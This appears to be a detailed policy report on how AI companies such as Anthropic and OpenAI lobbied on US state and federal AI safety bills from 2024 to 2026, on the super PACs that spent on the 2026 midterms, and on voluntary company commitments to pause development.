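| Before any harm, act only against a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Main fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders for any violation | Partly |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Included | Yes |
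| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency and a nine-member board kept several of its powers | Partly |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and models | Dropped | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements or breaches of the protocol | Also protects warnings about dangerous models when the employer has broken no law | No |
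| Expect less precise and reproducible testing procedures | Test details due before release instead of before training, but still detailed enough for outsiders to repeat | Partly |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Exempts "reasonable evaluation" but doesn't mention outsiders | Unclear |
| Remove criminal penalties and "perjury" | Removed | Yes |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all category | No such exclusion, and the catch-all stays | No |
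| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the state | Redacted version goes to the public and the attorney general, who can also demand the full one | Partly |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept in, but they may use the developer's reporting system | Partly |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million | Partly |
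| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Mentions neither as a remedy | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | No |

By this count, the final bill met three of the 15 requests, partly met seven and did not meet four. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called it "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which seems fair.

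The partial concessions left the bill stricter than Anthropic had proposed on fine-tuning, but arguably softer on publishing the protocol. If a model cost $1 billion to train, Anthropic's rule would have exempted anyone who spent up to $100 million fine-tuning it, ten times the bill's limit. Anthropic also wanted the state to enforce the duty to publish before any harm occurred. Under the final text, a developer that never published a protocol could face a court order, but could face the main fines only if the failure caused harm or an imminent threat.

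The bill also became stricter on audits, which would have started in 2026 instead of 2028. *Calvin, in SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, adds that the state's rules for auditors became binding. Calvin worked for a group that co-sponsored the bill.

Other companies besides Anthropic asked for changes. Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Calvin attributes the removal of uniform pricing to both start-ups and larger companies. Anthropic probably deserves most credit for the reasonable care clause, because it had asked for almost exactly that clause and Wiener added it within weeks.

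From the New World, a newsletter that opposed SB 1047, claimed that Wiener had only renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models. That isn't quite right, because the June amendments had already placed the division under the board. But the newsletter had a point, because the Government Operations Agency took over the division's authority to set thresholds and regulate auditors. Anthropic also complained about this.

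### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

Anthropic never fully endorsed the amended bill. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain. It also warned that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set rules on national security risks from AI. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Wiener, 2024) that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". However, a company can accept every provision of a bill and still think that the wrong government is passing it.

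Google and Meta also objected to SB 1047, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*. The US Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" a week before the August amendments weakened parts of it.

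The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 Assembly votes and 27 Senate votes. The bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly.

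Newsom's main stated reason for rejecting the bill was that it singled out models by size and cost, even though a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a risky setting. Anthropic's letter led to changes in the bill's text, but none of its 15 requests would have resolved this objection. Anthropic wanted to keep the $100 million threshold and allow the state to raise it.

OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument, writing that California might well have to act alone if Congress didn't act. He may also have had reasons he didn't give publicly, because he was hearing from investors and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. So OpenAI may have contributed to the veto, but there is little evidence that it was decisive.

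### What the states passed next

In 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if they train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom signed it in September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it.

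SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July 2024 letter than the final version of SB 1047 was. It lets each company decide most of what goes in its safety plan, sets the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents that Anthropic had asked for, and doesn't require identity checks for cloud customers. But it leaves out shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Newsom's expert group had also recommended published safety plans and incident reports, so Wiener had a good reason to include them even without Anthropic's letter.

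OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European commitments. The law did something similar for incident reports, by allowing a state agency to accept an equivalent federal rule, but it didn't exempt OpenAI from its other requirements.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised that version as too broad. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill after its sponsors accepted a rewrite based largely on California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Hochul kept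 the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had opposed in California.

In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 became the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz (2026). OpenAI supports it, but two years earlier the company opposed SB 1047, which would also have required such audits.

California then took up auditing again. SB 813 deals with independent assessments of AI safety, and an early version would have given some protection from lawsuits to developers that passed an assessment. AB 1405 sets rules for AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills in 2026, though OpenAI only did so after they had passed.

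Companies that fight state laws have had mixed results. CCIA, a technology trade group, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. Lamont signed the bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. Colorado replaced its AI Act after xAI sued, and the new law relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

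The White House may have more influence over Republican states than any lab does. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect children who use chatbots. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February, the White House called it "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the state Senate's Republican leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

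The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't turn most Republican voters against him. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Anthropic lobbied against the ban. In a *New York Times* article that June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard for AI companies instead.

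Anthropic's opposition made it harder for supporters to claim that the labs agreed. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with Senator Ted Cruz and then abandoned it, partly because she feared it would weaken protections for children and musicians. Within hours, the Senate voted 99–1 against the ban. Her withdrawal explains the defeat much better than Anthropic's lobbying does, and she was worried about different harms than Anthropic was.

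The Trump administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws. After the December 2025 executive order, the White House published a framework on 20 March 2026 that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these steps was a statute, so they have probably mainly made state legislators more cautious so far.

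The labs disagree about whether federal AI rules should override state ones (preemption). Google asked for preemption, while Anthropic would accept it only if the federal law is rigorous. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation, but by September 2026 it wanted mandatory national rules.

CCIA says that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. Without it, the estimate drops to about $39 billion. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about conflicting rules. He told the panel that Keith covered that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. A large company can hire lawyers to handle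 this, but a small one might leave the state.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal proposal began as a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. It also covered subjects such as workforce training and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

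The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected to the three-year freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought the harm from its preemption of state laws outweighed the benefits.

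The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. On 23 July they introduced one of these, the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules and a narrower preemption clause. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft because of preemption, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors addressed much of these groups' specific complaint within seven weeks and gained their critics' support, which is better evidence of influence than most labs can offer.

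Trahan's office quoted nine organisations, none of which was an AI company. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors may also have consulted AI labs and chosen not to publicise it.

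The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements for smaller developers. The thresholds below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents |
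| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, with a compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months | Hire a federally licensed organisation to keep assessing whether the precautions are good enough |

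Violating the reporting or auditing rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Those procedures could make the bill more attractive to a lab that has already dealt with Commerce. Under the bill, a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the emergency power. But the bill might not have stopped the June order against Anthropic, since Commerce issued it under export controls and cited national security.

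OpenAI backs the bill's audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates alike supported disclosure and third-party audits, and he thought Congress could move quickly on both (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

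Trahan's November draft mostly moved away from what industry had asked for. By protecting stricter state laws, it would deny Google the override of state laws it had wanted and leave in place many of the differences between states that CCIA complains about. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The draft would keep the audit requirement that OpenAI supports.

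The new preemption clause also creates a practical problem, because someone has to decide which law is stricter. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but impose smaller fines. If judges compare the laws as a whole, a developer may not know which audit schedule applies until a court rules.

Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

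### Whether Anthropic is trying to capture regulators

In October 2025, after Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of causing a wave of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and that SB 53 exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

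The thresholds support Amodei's argument, at least for start-ups. Few young companies can afford a training run above 10^26 operations, and those that can are exempt from most of SB 53 until they earn $500 million. In its 2024 letters, Anthropic also asked California to exempt more companies that fine-tune existing models. A lab trying to burden small rivals would presumably have asked for fewer exemptions.

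Sacks's argument is stronger for companies just above a threshold. Suppose complying with a law costs any developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). A company earning $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic, at its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.03%. If the smaller company had to raise its prices to cover this, Anthropic might gain customers. The smaller company would have good reason to resent Anthropic's support for the law, whatever Anthropic's motive.

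The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem. Anthropic's revenue is well above $5 billion, and it almost certainly spends enough on AI to be in the top tier with OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it would have to pay for continuing assessments that a developer earning $3 billion could skip. Anthropic might still gain a little on a rival with worse safety practices, but the bill would be an odd way to suppress smaller competitors.

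Anthropic's requests about cloud computing look more self-interested. It asked California to drop identity checks on large cloud customers and rules on uniform pricing. It said the checks duplicated federal rules and the pricing rules had nothing to do with catastrophes. Both points may be right, but the changes would also have benefited its investors Amazon and Alphabet, which own two of the largest cloud businesses. Anthropic also wanted more time to report incidents and whistleblower protections to cover fewer people. This all looks like ordinary lobbying to reduce its own costs, which is less sinister than regulatory capture but still a reason to be sceptical of its advice.

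The claim that Anthropic caused the state laws is weak. Wiener introduced SB 1047 more than five months before Anthropic's letter, and Anthropic didn't support the original bill. Most of the AI bills that states considered in 2025 had nothing to do with frontier models.

The accusation of fear-mongering is harder to settle. In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. Mythos arrived 20 months later with cyber abilities that alarmed the government. According to Bullock, Trump officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security but changed their tone after Mythos. This makes the cyber warning look reasonable, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is right about biological weapons or about models escaping human control. Officials also learned about Mythos largely from Anthropic.

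### Whether company support weakened the laws

Critics on the other side worry that labs back safety laws only after getting legislators to remove the difficult parts. An earlier version of SB 53, for example, would eventually have required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement in September 2025, shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. The maximum fine under SB 53 is also only $1 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million fine for a first violation involving a model with $1 billion in computing costs, although only after harm or an imminent threat.

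But those larger fines never took effect, because Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 should be compared with the strictest bill that could have become law in 2025. Newsom might have accepted audits, since his own expert group favoured third-party evaluation. If so, legislators gave up more than they needed to, perhaps to reduce industry opposition. If he would have vetoed a second strict bill, SB 53 was a gain.

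The history of RAISE is more worrying because the full legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which Hochul weakened before signing. Both labs welcomed the weaker law, but many technology companies had opposed the original, so it is unclear how much the labs' support mattered. The labs could at least cite SB 53 as a model they had come to accept.

The 2026 bills show that AI legislation has not steadily weakened. Illinois required annual audits with OpenAI's support, and the FRONTIER Act's penalties could reach $365 million for one violation that lasted a year. The Mythos release and the Hugging Face attack probably explain more of this than any change in the labs' views, because they gave legislators stronger reasons to act and left OpenAI with fewer good arguments against outside checks.

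A federal law could still leave the public with weaker protection. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the government would have 180 days to write some of the replacement rules. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until those rules were ready. The standard for the assessments is also loose, because a model's precautions are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that predicts enormous benefits could therefore justify a very large risk.

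These are the main civilian bills, with the positions that companies took and what happened afterwards:

| Bill | Company positions | Changes after companies spoke | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic wanted amendments, then gave cautious approval; OpenAI, Google and Meta objected; Musk supported it | Three of Anthropic's 15 requests met, seven partly | Newsom vetoed it |
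| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance | Audits dropped before Anthropic's endorsement; limited recognition of federal rules | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Clark criticised the first version; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final one | Smaller fines; release ban removed | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | OpenAI supports it | No change clearly due to a company | Law, with annual audits |
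| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic backed both | None after OpenAI's endorsement | Passed by the legislature |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | xAI sued | Replaced with a weaker law while the suit was pending | New law signed in May 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | CCIA opposed it and sought a veto | None after the veto request | Law |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | The White House, rather than a lab, led the known opposition | None | Died in the state Senate |
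| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Anthropic opposed it | A compromise to shorten it collapsed | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | OpenAI backs the audits; Anthropic wants no preemption without a rigorous federal law | November draft protects stricter state laws and adds audits | Pending in the House |

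## Election spending by AI companies and their backers

Two networks of political groups, one wanting lighter AI rules and the other stricter ones, spent a combined total of roughly $117 million on the midterms of 3 November 2026. Any bill that stalls this winter will go to the Congress elected then.

### The two networks

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 and supports one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. By June 2026 it had $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

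Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how Fairshake attacked candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and helped friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

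Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who criticised OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency rules for frontier labs and limits on chip exports, and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Its central body, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It passes money to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Public First, which backs candidates from either party.

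Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. It barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, a spokesperson told Transformer for *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, though many news outlets assumed that the money would pay for campaign ads. Amodei personally gave $1 million directly to a super PAC, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

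Anthropic's restriction may matter less than it seems, because its gift may have allowed Public First Action to spend more of other donors' money on elections. A nonprofit of this kind can't make election work its primary activity, which in practice usually means keeping it below half of total spending. If Public First Action spends $20 million from Anthropic on public education, it can spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections without exceeding that limit.

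| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, but not for federal elections; smaller sums from Amodei and other individuals |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on congressional primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
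| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The primary spending figures come from Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, and the last two rows come from NDTV Profit.

These totals don't all measure the same thing. Leading the Future said its network raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's FEC filing showed only $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First's own count is also far above the roughly $24 million its committees had reported spending directly on congressional races by late October. The difference may include issue advertising, state races and last-minute spending.

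Meta's own super PACs include the American Technology Excellence Project, which it set up in 2025 to support candidates for state office.

### What the ads talked about

Many viewers wouldn't have guessed that AI money paid for the ads they saw. An ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump praising her. One for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, said she stood up to drug companies. At least one AI super PAC ran ads about immigration enforcement.

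The first ads from Public First were more relevant to the subject. They praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips from China, according to Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

A donor who wants a friendly legislator has good reason to run whichever ads are most likely to win the seat. But a candidate who wins by campaigning on drug prices has no mandate for any particular AI policy. The ads' subjects also suggest that the networks' consultants often didn't expect an AI message to win many votes.

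### Alex Bores's primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, an open Manhattan seat that a Democrat was almost certain to win. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks in this race, or 42% of their primary spending. About $8.2 million was spent against Bores and $13.2 million for him, though NDTV Profit puts his support at $15 million.

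Bores lost on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won 38.9% of the vote to Bores's 34.9%, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 10.9%.

Leading the Future's money could have decided the race. Bores lost by 4,303 votes out of about 107,900, so he would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of those who voted, had chosen him instead. Eight million dollars of attack ads could plausibly have changed that many votes.

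But Lasher had other advantages. Former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years, and Governor Hochul both endorsed him. He had worked for both of them, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

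The attacks may also have helped Bores by making him better known. He rose from 11% around the start of March to 26% in mid-May in one pollster's surveys. Lasher rose from 11% to 23% in the same polls, partly because fewer voters were undecided by then. Bores used the attack ads to argue that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI.

In an interview during the campaign, Bores couldn't name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, so his defeat doesn't show that Democrats in Manhattan rejected AI regulation. Leading the Future may have kept a knowledgeable advocate of AI regulation out of Congress without changing how his district's representative will vote.

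Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Legislators considering an AI bill could take Bores's defeat as a warning, but they might also notice that Public First spent considerably more defending him than Leading the Future spent attacking him.

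Leading the Future also lost funding over its win. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI's staff, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again. By September, OpenAI was listing the RAISE Act among the state frameworks it supported. Less than three months earlier, Leading the Future, funded largely by OpenAI's president and one of OpenAI's investors, had helped defeat the law's sponsor.

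### The general election

Both networks largely avoided close races in the autumn. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future gave a more flattering explanation, though both could be true. It said that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

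The main exception was the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her. She lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

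*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) says in its subheadline that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That claim is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48, unless it refers only to competitive races.

Several Republicans backed by Public First lost, but the Democrats it backed did better. It helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Public First also spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, survive a primary.

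In Florida's 25th district, the networks ended up on opposite sides. Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz during the primaries, and Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but Democrats won seats across the country that night, including some they had thought were out of reach, so the result is weak evidence of either network's influence.

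### Why the win rates say little

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. The gap could come entirely from which candidates they chose. As a hypothetical example, suppose candidates in safe seats win 97% of the time and those in close races win half the time. If Leading the Future backed 40 candidates in safe seats and eight in close races, it should expect about 43 wins even if its money had no effect. If Public First backed five in safe seats and 12 in close races, it should expect about 11.

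Leading the Future chose likely winners. In Senate primaries in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, it supported candidates Trump had endorsed, and at least two of them were already front-runners, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Public First also spent money on the Oklahoma candidate, Kevin Hern, so no one could tell from his primary which network's policy Republican voters preferred.

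A candidate who believes AI money beat him may be wrong. Al Olszewski lost Montana's Republican House primary to Flint by 30 points after a Leading the Future committee spent $877,000 on ads for Flint. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, and the ads probably don't explain such a large margin by themselves.

Spending can also look ineffective when donors back candidates who are already struggling. Graham was in trouble before most of the money arrived, which may be why donors gave it. She might have lost by more without the ads, so her defeat doesn't show that they had no effect.

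A better test would compare how the networks' candidates and similar candidates who got no AI money performed relative to forecasts made before the networks spent anything. For South Carolina, that would mean checking whether Graham did better or worse relative to the forecast than Republican Senate candidates in other conservative states.

Even a network that wins elections may not get the policy it wants. To test whether its spending affected votes on AI, researchers would have to compare the members it supported with similar members it didn't support. A difference in their votes wouldn't by itself show that the money caused it, because both networks look for candidates who already agree with them. The new Congress hasn't met, so nobody can make this comparison yet.

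Early signs of Leading the Future's influence are mixed. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship but supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

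The network also backed Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, as a proven champion on AI. He still introduced the bill a month after Bores lost. His reluctance about the November draft may also be unrelated to the money, since he wants preemption himself.

### Voters or donors

NBC's exit poll asked voters how much AI and data centres mattered to their choice of candidates. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that 56% called them "crucial" or "a major factor". In the same poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

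It is easy to read too much into the 56% figure. The question combined AI with data centres, so the figure includes voters angry about electricity bills as well as those who fear an AI catastrophe. People also tend to call an issue important when they are asked only about that issue. HR NEWS reported just before the election that voters didn't yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

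Other polls measure different worries:

- In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).
- In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half were more concerned than excited, in both parties, and only about 10% were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026).

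None of these questions covered audits, incident reports or preemption. A candidate could satisfy most of these voters by opposing a local data centre and then vote in Congress to override every state AI law.

Candidates' general attitude to AI therefore seems to depend more on voters than on donors. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry, and Donalds moved away from the position of the people who had paid for his ads. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues.

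Donors probably have more influence over details that few voters follow, such as the wording of a preemption clause. They also don't need many allies just to stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he mentioned the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

### Two objections to the money

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, argues that AI companies and their backers are buying favourable rules. It counts more than $180 million that they gave to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Saurav Ghosh, one of its directors, told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely going to pay off" in the new Congress. He said this before an election in which the industry's riskiest candidates lost. The centre also thinks earlier gifts to Trump brought clear returns, but Trump may have favoured light regulation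 anyway because he wants the United States to lead in AI.

This objection applies to Anthropic as well as to OpenAI's president. Anthropic responds that "vast resources" were already going to groups that oppose AI safety efforts, and that it didn't want to stay out while others made policy. Leading the Future's co-strategist, Zac Moffatt, says his side wants innovation along with responsible policies that protect workers and families. Both are in effect arguing that the policies they favor are good for the public. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint that ordinary voters can't spend $20 million to make the same case.

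The other objection is that company money discredits the cause it supports. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, even though transparency is its top policy priority. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." The arrangement may be standard, but a group that asks AI companies to disclose more than they have to could reasonably do the same.

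The money behind Bores was also a liability during the campaign. Public First and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen supported him, and his opponents said he would be a puppet of the crypto industry. After the election, Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign". Voters who distrust the whole industry may not distinguish Anthropic from those parts, though Public First's supporters would say it isn't one of them.

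Anthropic could have avoided some of this criticism by disclosing the restriction on its gift, but it didn't do so until Transformer asked. According to Transformer, the silence probably helped Public First, because politicians who believed that Anthropic would pay for campaigns had less reason to fear Leading the Future. If so, the gift affected the election partly because politicians held a mistaken belief that Anthropic could have corrected.

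## Agreements among AI companies to limit or slow development

A lab that can't get a safety law passed can still hold back its own models and ask its rivals to do the same. Most promises to hold back are voluntary commitments that no law enforces, so a company can drop them when they become expensive.

### Promises made alone

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. The promise didn't depend on what other labs did.

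On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to delay development unilaterally. Such a large policy rewrite probably took months, so the timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon influenced it. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development on its own only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

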